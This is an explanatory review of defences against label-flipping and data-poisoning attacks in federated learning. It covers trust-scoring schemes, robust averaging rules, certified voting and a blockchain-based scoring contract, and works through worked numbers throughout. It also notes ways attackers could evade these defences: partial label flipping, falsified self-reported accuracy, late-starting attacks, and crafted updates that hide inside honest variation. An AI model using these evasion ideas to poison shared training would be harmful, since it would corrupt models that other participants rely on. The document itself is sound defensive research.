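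Cao and colleagues used 100 root examples and had 20% of clients invert every label. In a task that recognises people's activities from phone sensors, this raised FedAvg's error rate from 3% to 17%, while FLTrust's stayed at 4%. On photographs, FedAvg's error rate rose from 16% to 21%, while FLTrust's stayed at 18%. The root examples could not have replaced the clients, because a model trained only on those examples had an error rate of 21% on unevenly distributed digits, against 5% for FLTrust.

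This result depends on the cut-off at zero. When Cao and colleagues removed it, inverted labels raised the error rate on those digits to 90%. Inverting every label affects the output weights of nearly every class, so the updates tend to point away from the server's. With the cut-off, FLTrust withstood the attacks on those digits when up to 90% of clients were malicious.

A client that flips only one class is much harder to exclude, because most of its update is still correct. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, FLTrust used a root set of 1,000 sketches kept from the model's central training. It cut the success rate of the three-client attack from 12.6% to 0.8%, but it never excluded a client, since all ten scored above zero in every round of every test.

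The scores reduced the malicious clients' weight without removing it. Averaged over the 50 rounds, honest clients scored 0.413 and malicious ones 0.227. The three malicious clients therefore held 3 × 0.227 / (3 × 0.227 + 7 × 0.413) = 19% of the weight, compared with 34.3% under FedAvg. Weighting all ten clients equally, regardless of dataset size, would by itself have cut their share to 30%.

A rough calculation suggests why this was enough. Malicious clients held 64.3% of the circles, but if each client's circles count in proportion to its new weight, the falsely labelled share falls to about 45%. Most of the labels for circles, by weight, are then true, so the model should mostly answer "circle", based on the earlier result for pooled data. The calculation leaves out the rescaling of updates, which also limited the attack.

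FLTrust therefore protected the model without establishing who had attacked it. The scores of 0.227 and 0.413 are group averages, so they don't show whether every malicious client scored below every honest one. In the test with a single malicious client, that client averaged 0.234, although it had relabelled only 31 of its roughly 1,200 training sketches and its attack had no measurable effect. Its low score could reflect those 31 labels or an unusual mix of sketches, so the score would not justify a fine.

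### Biased or missing root sets

FLTrust depends on a root set that resembles the federation's data. Cao and colleagues tested root sets in which one digit was over-represented. When that digit made up 60% of the images, the error rate on evenly distributed digits was 5%, with or without inverted labels. At 80%, the error rate was still 5% without an attack but rose to 78% with one. An operator who tested such a system only with honest clients would miss this weakness. FLTrust may also fail if someone poisons the root set.

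A clean and balanced root set may still not help when clients' data differ greatly. Li and colleagues divided digits among 20 clients in four groups, with about 90% of each client's data coming from its group's selection of classes. The five clients in one group relabelled their 5s as 8s. Under FLTrust, the model's accuracy on 5s was 53% when clients held similar data and 0% when they did not. After 100 rounds, FLTrust still gave the malicious clients about 10% of the weight and gave the honest groups unequal shares.

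This result may exaggerate the effect of the attack, because the model also recognised none of the 8s, although nobody had changed their labels. Li and colleagues report no test of FLTrust on the skewed data without malicious clients, so it is unclear how much the skew alone would have reduced accuracy.

Their alternative, Honest Score selection, uses the clean data to measure accuracy class by class. The server tests each client's model on every class and gives more weight to classes on which the current global model does badly:

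score of client i = Σ_c (client i's accuracy on c) × (1 − global accuracy on c)

Suppose the global model's accuracies on three classes are 24%, 55% and 57%, which makes the weights 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. A client with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 65% scores 1.19. Another with 41%, 80% and 97% has the same average accuracy but scores 1.09, because it does worse on the first class, the one most likely to be under attack. The server averages only the highest-scoring clients.

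On the skewed digits, this raised accuracy on 5s to 66% and overall accuracy to 88%, compared with 72% for FLTrust. In one test on pictures of clothing, malicious clients' updates were included in the average only twice. But the method needs far more clean data, equal to 5% of all training data in these tests, and that data must include correct examples of the attacked class. The server must also know in advance what share of clients is malicious, because it rejects a fixed proportion every round. Li and colleagues assume that clients' data are similar in variety and amount. An honest clinic that has seen few cases of the weakest class could score badly for that reason alone.

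For many federations, the main obstacle is obtaining clean data. A company can pay people to label digits, and Google has asked employees to type on its keyboard to produce root data. A group of hospitals would need expert diagnoses for a sample of patients that represents those at all its members. If one hospital supplied the sample, FLTrust would give more weight to updates from hospitals with similar patients.

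### Asking clients how well the model fits

Some detectors need neither a root set nor any inspection of updates, only one number from each client. In *AntiFLipper*, which Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) designed specifically against false labels, each client tests the current global model on its own labelled data and reports the accuracy. If honest clients have shaped the model, its accuracy should be low on false labels.

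The server starts by giving each of N clients a trust of 1/N. After every round, it compares the client's accuracy aⱼ with the average ā:

new trust = old trust ± 0.1 × (ā − aⱼ)²

The sign is minus for clients below the average and plus for those above it. The server sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1 and uses them as weights in the average. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which each client's trust is below 0.0005 and permanently excludes a client after six such rounds.

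Suppose there are 100 clients, each with a trust of 0.01. If 60 honest clients report 97% and 40 with wholly false labels report 1%, the average is 58.6%. Each malicious client loses 0.1 × 0.576² = 0.033, which is more than its entire trust, so its weight immediately falls to zero.

Rahman and colleagues tested the system with 40% of clients malicious. Those clients swapped every label within fixed pairs, so 0s became 1s and 1s became 0s. AntiFLipper identified exactly the right clients in all four settings. For digits, it excluded all 40 of the malicious clients by round 9 when data were evenly distributed and by round 11 when they were not. The six-round rule makes round 8 the earliest possible. For photographs, it excluded all eight by rounds 15 and 18. They also compared it with other methods, averaging accuracy on photographs over all the rounds:

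| Method | Evenly distributed data | Unevenly distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Projection of output-layer updates (2020) | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

All three detectors did about equally well on evenly distributed data. On unevenly distributed data, the 2020 method was hardly better than no defence, and LFighter lost about five points.

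This attack gives AntiFLipper the clearest possible signal, because every malicious label is false. Clients that flipped only one class in ten would report about 87% in the example above, and their penalty would be 0.00036 per round, about a ninetieth as large. Removing their initial trust would take nearly 30 rounds, and normal differences between clients might hide the gap altogether. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that partial flipping could evade the system but did not test it.

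AntiFLipper also relies on clients to report their accuracy truthfully, because a client that sends a figure near the average escapes the penalty. It therefore requires software that clients cannot alter. Assuming truthful reports is reasonable when the client is a mail provider whose users mark spam as legitimate, because the provider has no reason to lie, but much less so when the client is a hospital that falsifies its own records and runs its own servers.

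Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, rely on a different reported number. Each client sends its training loss ℓ, a measure of how badly the model fits its labels. The server calculates how much the loss has changed since the previous round:

Δ = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / (ℓₜ₋₁ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if its loss jumps, or if its loss stays high and barely changes, which may mean that the client isn't really training. It gives flagged clients less weight for several rounds, then restores their weight if they behave normally.

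With five clients, one of them malicious, final accuracy on digits was 84%, compared with 41% for FedAvg. The malicious client in this test falsified its reported loss, not its labels. FedAvg doesn't use the reported loss, so a false loss alone cannot explain why FedAvg's accuracy fell to 41%. Bhaskar and colleagues do not say what else the malicious client did to the model.

The method may also miss the clearest sign of false labels, a persistently high loss. When a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the usual loss is 0.11 with the true label and 2.3 with the false one. A client that inverts its labels throughout training would therefore have a high loss, but that loss need not jump. The stagnation rule might catch this client, but it would equally catch an honest client with difficult cases. As with AntiFLipper, a client could also report a false but plausible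 number.

### Honest clients that disagree with the model

The server can use the output layer to tell some honest outliers from attackers. At both the student clinic without diabetics and the clinic that labels all its diabetics healthy, every label is 0. If a trained model gives healthy patients a 0.1 probability of diabetes and diabetic patients 0.9, the student clinic's average value of p − y is 0.1. If half the other clinic's patients are diabetic, its average is 0.5. The server can read this average directly from the constant term that the output layer keeps for each class. Before training, when the model gives everyone 0.5, both clinics average 0.5, so the server cannot tell them apart this way.

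The server cannot tell correct labels from false ones when an honest client bases its labels on information missing from the features. Suppose a clinic treats many patients whose blood sugar is high only because they take steroids, and the features don't record steroid use. The clinic correctly labels these patients 0, but the model predicts 0.9. Their coefficient is +0.9, the same as for a diabetic patient with the same readings who is falsely labelled 0.

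Rahman and colleagues accept that an honest client with very skewed or poor-quality data may look just like an attacker. AntiFLipper's six-round rule helps a client that has one bad round, but not one whose patients are always unusual. Its perfect record comes from data that differed only moderately between clients. A persistent anomaly can justify an audit of the client's records, which would be a better way to tell whether the client is honest than another round of training.

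### Clients that behave well at first

A client could train honestly until the server trusts it, then start falsifying its labels. Waiting makes sense for an attacker because the model tends to recover from damage done in early rounds. But the model is also more accurate by then, which makes false labels easier to detect. When the model assigns the true class a probability of 0.99, a false label has 99 times the coefficient of a true one.

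Clients that behaved well in earlier rounds get little protection from these detectors if they later attack. LFighter and FLTrust evaluate each round separately. In AntiFLipper, clients gain trust only by exceeding the average, so trust hardly grows while all clients are honest. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that began halfway through training and attacks in one round out of every 15. Accuracy stayed at about 97% on digits and between 70.6% and 72.7% on photographs, but they did not report whether the system identified the attackers.

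A client that attacks very late could escape identification even if its attack does no harm. If it starts in the last five rounds, it cannot accumulate the six low-trust rounds that AntiFLipper requires before excluding a client, though its weight may still drop to zero immediately if all its labels are false. Assessing each round separately has the opposite drawback, because a client that LFighter discards in one round can return in the next with no record against it.

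### When malicious clients are the majority

Detectors that compare clients with one another need a model shaped mainly by honest clients. If the model gives circles a probability of 0.5, true and false labels produce coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. If false labels dominate training and the model classifies circles as donuts with 90% confidence, the honest clients have the larger coefficients. AntiFLipper would then penalise them for low accuracy, and LFighter could discard them as the smaller group.

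Jebreel and colleagues assume that at most half of the clients holding the source class are malicious, except where each client has only one class. Even this limit isn't always enough, because a few clients can hold most of the class's examples, as in the sketch experiment.

A root set gives the server a reference that malicious clients cannot outvote, but FLTrust needs some honest updates to weight more heavily. When all ten clients in the sketch experiment relabelled their circles, the attack ended up as successful as under FedAvg and took only two more rounds to pass 80% success. Every client scored above zero because at least 64% of its labels were true.

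## Do robust averaging rules help against false labels?

A server can also protect the model without judging individual clients, by replacing the average with a robust aggregator, a rule that limits how far a minority of updates can move the result. These rules help against false labels when clients hold similar data, and some still help when the data differ moderately. When clients' data are very different, the plain average often does better, because the rules also suppress honest clients' updates.

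### Five rules on five numbers

Suppose five clinics of equal size each send an update for a single weight. Three honest clinics send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fourth honest clinic, which has unusual patients, sends 1.9. The fifth clinic inverts its labels and sends −1.2. The ideal result is 1.2, the average of the four honest updates.

- Norm bounding shrinks every update that is longer than a fixed cap and then averages. With a cap of 1.0, the server averages 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0.
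- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If the server expects one false client, it drops one value at each end, leaving 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1.
- Krum selects one client's whole update, the one closest to its neighbours. With n clients, of which the server expects q to be false, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours. The update of 1.0 has the lowest total, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.
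- Centred clipping starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull away from it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping. In its one-step form, with a clipping radius τ, the result is

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

If v is 0.9 and τ is 0.5, the five updates pull v by −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.5. The average pull is 0.04, so the result is 0.94. When v is zero, centred clipping is the same as norm bounding.

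The last column below shows what happens if the fifth clinic skips training and sends −100.

| Rule | Fifth clinic sends −1.2 | Fifth clinic sends −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.72 | −19.04 |
| Norm bounding | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centred clipping | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Every robust rule gives the same result in both columns, while the plain mean is useless against the crafted update. Against inverted labels, the mean's error is much smaller, and norm bounding does even worse than the mean. The inverted update isn't unusually large, so the cap removes more from the honest clinics' updates than from the false one. The other robust rules fall short of 1.2 because they limit the honest update of 1.9 as well as the false one of −1.2.

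### What a robust rule can guarantee

Peng and colleagues, whose 2024 paper defined label poisoning, measure a rule by comparing its error with the spread of the honest updates. If ȳ is the average of the honest updates, a rule R is ρ-robust when, for any set of updates,

‖R(y₁, …, y_W) − ȳ‖ ≤ ρ · max ‖y_w − ȳ‖

where W is the number of clients and the maximum covers only the honest ones. A smaller ρ is better. In the example, the largest honest deviation is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, and the median's error of 0.2 is 0.29 times that. The plain mean's error is 0.69 times the deviation with the inverted client and 29 times with the crafted update. It can be made as large as the attacker likes, so no fixed ρ holds for the mean.

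No rule can make ρ arbitrarily small. If a share δ of clients is false, Peng and colleagues prove that a ρ-robust rule exists only when δ is below one half, and that

ρ ≥ min{δ / (1 − 2δ), 1}

With 10% false clients, the limit is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, because the server can't distinguish between two situations. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is false, all the honest clients agree on 0, so the rule must output exactly 0. If instead the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is false, the honest average is 1/9, and the honest client that sent 1 deviates from it by 8/9. An output of 0 is then off by 1/9, which is 0.125 times that deviation. Any rule that always removes a lone attacker will therefore also remove a lone honest outlier.

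### Why false labels do limited damage to the mean

A false label changes only the coefficient p − y in the output-layer formula from the previous section. That coefficient stays between −1 and 1, and the features remain genuine. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that a false-label client's gradient stays within some distance A of the honest average. Their proof covers softmax regression (logistic regression with many classes) on non-negative features such as pixel values. They write ξ for the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and that average, so ξ measures heterogeneity.

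Peng and colleagues then compare the error that remains after long training, measured by the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss. The guaranteed upper bound on this error is proportional to ρ²ξ² for a ρ-robust rule and to δ²A² for the plain mean, with the same constant. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of δ² · min(A², ξ²) unless it knows which clients are honest. When A is no larger than about ξ, the mean matches this lower bound apart from constant factors, so they call it order-optimal.

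With 10% false clients, even an ideal robust rule has a ρ of 0.125. The mean has the better guarantee if 0.1A is less than 0.125ξ, that is, if false-label clients deviate less than 1.25 times as much as the most unusual honest client. If clients hold similar data, ξ is small and A is many times larger, so the robust rule has the better guarantee. The mean can have the better guarantee if every client holds a different class, because honest gradients then differ about as much as false ones.

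The next table gives the guaranteed errors when A and ξ are of the same order. It includes FABA, a rule that discards the updates furthest from the average. The right-hand columns show each error divided by the mean's error, leaving out constants.

| Rule | Guaranteed error | 10% false | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
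| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 2.0 | 6.3 | 100 | none |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Best possible | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trimmed mean's factor rises steeply because 1 − 2δ falls from 0.8 at 10% false clients to 0.2 at 40%, and 1/0.2² is 25. When four clients in ten are false, the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest values for each weight and averages the remaining two, so it loses most of the information from honest clients.

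These are worst-case guarantees, and two quantities of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. For ten clients with one class each, the bounds that Peng and colleagues prove allow A to be nearly eight times ξ, although the two were close in their measurements. An order-optimal guarantee also doesn't rule out harm. The mean's guarantee still holds when 60% of clients train on false labels, but inverted labels can then reverse every answer the model gives.

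### Ten clients, one of them false

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which relabelled every digit b as 9 − b. With softmax regression and data divided randomly among the clients, the robust rules were nearly as accurate as training without an attack, and the mean was clearly less accurate. When each client held all the images of one digit, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. In that setting, the mean also did best with neural networks trained on digits and photographs, and it generally remained the most accurate when two or three of the ten clients used false labels.

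In the one-digit setting, the model could not have learned the false client's digit under any rule, because no other client had images of it, so the highest achievable accuracy was about 90%. The mean's advantage came from the other nine digits, each of which could be learned only from a single honest client that looked like an outlier.

Real federations usually fall between these extremes. Peng and colleagues also trained a small neural network on data whose skew they varied with a parameter β, where a smaller β means that clients' data differ more. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent under the averaging rules and under LFighter, the clustering defence from the previous section.

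| β | Labels of the tenth client | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 | All false | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | True | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | All false | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | True | 94.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | All false | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
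| 0.01 | True | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | All false | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

When clients hold similar data, the choice of rule hardly affects accuracy. At a β of 0.1, FABA and LFighter are 11 points more accurate than the mean, so the case for the mean is weak at this level of skew. The mean is the most accurate rule under full inversion only at a β of 0.01. At every level of skew shown except that one, LFighter is more accurate with a client whose labels are all false than without one, probably because it discards some clients in every round even when all are honest. At a β of 0.03, it reaches 94.0% with the false client and 85.2% without.

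When the false client inverted each label with a probability of 60%, the mean stayed within about one point of its accuracy without false labels at every level of skew. With 10% false clients, centred clipping has a much weaker theoretical guarantee than the trimmed mean, but it was more accurate in every heavily skewed test.

Peng and colleagues recommend using the mean when clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or when false labels disturb the gradients about as much as heterogeneity does. An operator can't easily check either condition, because they can measure the spread of all the updates but don't know which are honest.

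The mean has a further advantage in federations without a server, where clients exchange models only with their neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that how well robust rules work in these federations depends on the largest share of false neighbours that any honest client has. If a client combines its own model with those of two neighbours, one of them false, that share is a third, even if only one client in ten is false overall. In their test with one digit per client, a weighted mean did equally well on two network layouts, while five robust rules did worse than it on one of them.

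### The cost to honest outliers

Robust rules can score lower than the plain mean when nobody attacks, as the table's rows with true labels show. At a β of 0.01, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points lower, and FABA and LFighter scored nearly eight points lower.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem with 20 honest clients and a dataset in which some digits were much more common than others. When clients held different digits, the plain mean and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

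For example, if 11 honest clients send +1 and 10 other honest clients send −1, the mean is close to zero, but the median and Krum both return +1, so the 10 clients in the minority have no influence on the result. More data from each client doesn't help, because the disagreement reflects real differences between the clients.

An attacker can exploit this without false labels or unusual updates. In the mimic attack that Karimireddy and colleagues devised, malicious clients copy one honest client's update, making it look more typical than it is. When five of 25 clients did this on skewed data, accuracy was 92.7% under the mean, 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum.

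Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. The group averages differ less than the original updates, so the rule is less likely to ignore a minority. However, one false client affects the average for its whole group. With 20 clients in pairs, a single false client affects one of ten group averages instead of one of 20 updates.

Centred clipping often handles differences between honest clients best, but *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reviews two studies in which the rule's performance dropped substantially under poisoning and skewed data.

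### Why crafted updates change the choice

The argument for the mean depends on A being limited, but a client that writes its own update can make A arbitrarily large. The mean is therefore an option only if the operator expects mislabelled records and no tampering with client software.

The difference between false data and arbitrary updates also affects how well a model works on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study instability, meaning how much a model can change when one honest training example changes. A method that is very sensitive to single examples may do well in training and badly on new data. For convex problems, such as logistic regression, and a rule that averages the most consistent subset of updates, they prove that f false-data clients out of n add instability in proportion to f/(n − f). For clients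 that send arbitrary updates, the corresponding term is √(f/(n − f)) when f is at least a third of n but not close to half. The term is larger still when f is close to half of n.

Their proof uses an attacker that watches the honest updates and sends an enormous number as soon as it notices a tiny change. A client that fixes its false dataset before training can't react this way. Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound when fewer than a third of clients misbehave, so the size of the gap in that range is uncertain.

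Attackers can also craft updates small enough to hide within the normal variation of honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the rule treats each round separately, a slight but constant push of this kind can keep a model away from the best solution. They suggest having each client send a running average of its updates, known as momentum, which cancels much of the random variation and exposes the constant push. This works best when the same clients return round after round, which hospitals do but phones usually don't.

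### Recent rules under both kinds of attack

Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, compared many rules on photographs with 20 clients, 20% of them malicious. Their method, FedCRF, estimates each client's reliability from its individual performance and its similarity to other clients, then keeps, reduces or excludes that client's contribution. The version shown below tests clients' models on a clean set of ten images per class. Zeno also scores updates on clean data, and Multi-Krum averages several updates that Krum ranks highly. The crafted attack, ALIE, hides small harmful changes within the spread of honest updates.

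| Rule | Accuracy, targeted label flipping | Attack success rate, label flipping | Accuracy, crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 83.2% | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.8% | 9.9% | 70.6% |
| Krum | 70.2% | 1.9% | 27.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 82.5% | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 77.4% | 3.4% | 76.4% |
| Zeno | 82.8% | 0.8% | 83.7% |
| FedCRF with clean data | 83.7% | 0.6% | 83.6% |

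How well a rule handles false labels is a poor guide to how well it handles crafted updates. The median and Zeno were almost equally accurate under label flipping, but their accuracy differed by nearly 30 points under ALIE. Krum had a low attack success rate, but it uses only one client's update in each round, which wastes all the other clients' data. FedAvg reached 84.5% without an attack, but the comparison doesn't include FedAvg under label flipping, so how much protection the robust rules added is unknown.

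*SRFed* (2026) groups clients layer by layer. In a test with digits distributed very unevenly across clients, it was the only method compared that kept high accuracy for the attacked class at every share of attackers. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports high accuracy under untargeted label flipping with up to 90% of clients malicious. That result can't extend to every kind of false label without outside information, because consistent false labels from a majority look like honest ones.

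EnCAgg, a rule that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, designed for changing numbers of attackers, gets outside information from at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It sets a clustering radius from the distances between known honest clients, and keeps the cluster that contains or lies closest to them. Isolated updates stay in for the next step.
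3. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, to connect it with honest outliers nearby.
4. The server clusters again, discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain in the honest cluster.

Without an attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy on photographs, close to the plain average's 82.0% and well above the median's 62.1%. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when up to 60% of clients sent crafted updates. The artificial points seem to have contributed little, since removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a test on news recommendations.

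Zhang and colleagues didn't test EnCAgg on label flipping. Updates trained on false labels may be harder for it to separate from honest ones, because the directions in which whole updates vary most may reflect honest differences in data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) likewise describes label-flipped updates as harder to distinguish from honest ones when data are skewed. A hospital could more easily vouch for a few partners than assemble a clean dataset, but those partners would still need to resemble the rest of the federation.

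Results from different papers are hard to compare. Under the same crafted attack on the same photo dataset, the trimmed mean scored 36.2% in the EnCAgg tests with 10% of clients malicious, but 70.6% in the FedCRF tests with 20%; the networks, training methods and data splits also differed. Raj P V and colleagues find that such inconsistent test conditions make defences harder to judge in general. For label flipping on skewed data, the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* advises filtering clients more cautiously, and adding a trusted signal such as clean validation data when the skew is strong.

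### Certified protection by majority vote

A robust rule limits changes to the model's weights, but doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides such a guarantee by training many separate models, each on a random selection of k of the n clients, and using their most common answer as the prediction for each example.

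A malicious client can affect only the models whose training included it. If m clients are malicious, the share of possible selections containing none of them is C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner still wins if its original lead satisfies

p₁ − p₂ > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

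where p₁ and p₂ are the two answers' shares of the vote. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten clients per model, about 18% of models include a malicious client, so a lead of more than 37 percentage points is safe. The guarantee covers false labels and crafted updates alike. When there are too many selections to train them all, the server trains a sample and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

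Using 500 models in this setting, Cao and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 88% on handwritten digits, meaning that for 88% of test images the ensemble gave the correct answer and 20 malicious clients were guaranteed not to change it. For the other 12%, the ensemble was either wrong, or correct but without a large enough lead for the guarantee. One drawback is that each model is trained on only 1% of the clients, which here means about 600 images. The server also has to train and run hundreds of models.

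The trade-off is stricter in a federation of ten hospitals. Certifying an answer against one malicious hospital requires a lead of more than 2k/10, where k is the number of hospitals used to train each model, so k can be at most four. When k is four, the server can train all 210 possible models, but it can certify an answer only if the lead exceeds 80 percentage points.

Each hospital then helps train 40% of the models. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, 60% of the models are trained without any cases of it and will usually outvote the others. When the vote protects a prediction from any single malicious hospital, an honest hospital can't correct that prediction alone either.

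## Can clients judge one another's models without a trusted referee?

Clients hold labelled data that the server lacks, so they can test one another's models on it. If most clients are honest and hold similar data, the median of the scores they give a model is a good measure of its quality, and nobody has to supply a clean dataset. The method works less well for honest clients with unusual data, who can end up with lower scores than an attacker that judges other clients' models truthfully.

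### A round of BlockFLow

BlockFLow, the ledger-based system that Mugunthan and colleagues designed against random and inverted data, has no server. A smart contract on Ethereum enforces the deadlines, collects the marks and pays out money. Whoever sets up the training chooses the number of rounds and lists the accounts that may join. The list matters because a client with several accounts would have several votes, and the participants have to check for themselves who owns each account. Every client locks up a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency. Each round then has five stages:

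1. Training: each client trains a model, adds privacy noise to it and uploads an encrypted copy to IPFS, a peer-to-peer file store. It records the file's address in the contract. The address depends on the file's contents, so the client can't replace the model later.
2. Retrieval: each client reports which models it could load. To stay in, a client must have loaded more than half of the models, and more than half of the clients must have loaded its own.
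3. Commitment: each client tests the remaining models on its own data and submits its marks in encrypted form.
4. Reveal: each client publishes its marks and the random values that it used to hide them. The contract checks that they match the earlier submission.
5. Scoring: the contract calculates a score for each client and returns part of the deposits in proportion to the scores. The clients average the models using the same scores as weights.

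A client that misses a deadline leaves the training and loses its deposit. After the last round, the contract pays out what remains.

The retrieval rule prevents an attacker from showing its model only to accomplices. If more than half the clients loaded a model and fewer than half are malicious, at least one honest client has a copy and can pass it on. The commitment stage prevents clients from copying one another's marks. Clients earn more for marks close to the median, so a client that saw the other marks first could submit the median without testing the model. Colluding clients can still share their marks privately.

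### How the contract calculates a score

Marks run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy or F1, whichever the clients agree on. The contract works out two numbers for each client. One is the median mark for the client's model, divided by the highest median in the round. The other depends on how well the client judged. If it gave a model the mark s and the median for that model is m, the quality of that evaluation is

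max(0, (0.5 − |s − m|) / (0.5 + |s − m|))

A mark equal to the median scores 1, a mark 0.1 away scores 0.67, and a mark 0.5 or more away scores 0. The contract divides the client's lowest score by the highest of all clients' lowest scores in that round. The client's overall score is the lower of this result and its model's score, so a client needs both a good model and accurate marks.

This makes guessing risky. If every model in the round deserves about 0.80, a client can give each one 0.80 without testing any and get a perfect evaluation score. But if one model deserves 0.20, the guess is off by 0.60 and the client's evaluation score is 0.

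Using the median mark limits how far a minority of colluders can move a model's score. Suppose three honest clients give a model 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, and two colluders each give it 1. The median is 0.84, the highest honest mark, while the mean is 0.88. If the colluders give it 0 instead, the median falls only to 0.76, but the mean falls to 0.48. Colluders can push the median outside the range of honest marks only if they supply at least half of all the marks.

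Mugunthan and colleagues conclude that a colluding minority can't materially change the marks. This is true when honest clients roughly agree. But if honest clinics with different patients give the same model marks of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, two colluders can choose any final mark between 0.50 and 0.90.

### A five-client example

Suppose four honest clients have models that score 0.80 on true labels. The fifth client's score depends on both its own model and the labels it uses to judge the others. On true labels, a model trained on inverted labels scores 0.20 and one trained on random labels scores 0.50. The last row shows an honest clinic with a good model but unusual patients. Another client's model scores 0.35 less than the median on those patients.

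| Fifth client | Scaled median mark | Evaluation score | Overall score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted labels, also used for judging | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Inverted labels, judges with true ones | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| Random labels, also used for judging | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| Random labels, judges with true ones | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 | 13.5% |
| Honest outlier | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 4.2% |

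In the first row, the client tests good models on inverted labels, so it gives them 0.20 when the median is 0.80. Those marks are 0.60 off, so the client scores 0. If it judges with the true labels, its marks are perfect and only its bad model lowers its score. Its overall score is then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and its share of the average is 0.25/4.25 = 5.9%.

BlockFLow limits the harm from inverted labels much better than equal weighting does. With logistic regression, one inverter among five clients shrinks the shared model's weights to 60% of their honest size under equal weighting, and to 88% under BlockFLow. But the inverted model still has some influence, which contradicts Mugunthan and colleagues' claim that the system filters out all malicious clients as long as they are a minority. This happens because the formula doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with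 two equally common classes. If the contract subtracted 0.50 from each median score and set negative results to zero, neither the inverted nor the random model would have any influence.

Under the formula, a client can also score lower for a mistake than for sabotage. A saboteur knows which labels it inverted, so it can judge other models with the true ones and keep a score of 0.25. A hospital that has accidentally coded "healthy" as 1 doesn't know its labels are wrong, so it uses them to judge the other models and scores 0.

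The honest outlier does worse than both attackers who judge truthfully. Its evaluation score is (0.5 − 0.35)/(0.5 + 0.35) = 0.18, even though its model is as good as anyone's. Only the worst evaluation counts, so one unusual mark is enough to lower the score. A small client can also score poorly by chance. If a clinic tests an 80% accurate model on 25 patients, its mark will be off by 0.16 or more about 7% of the time, and an error of 0.16 reduces the evaluation score to about 0.52.

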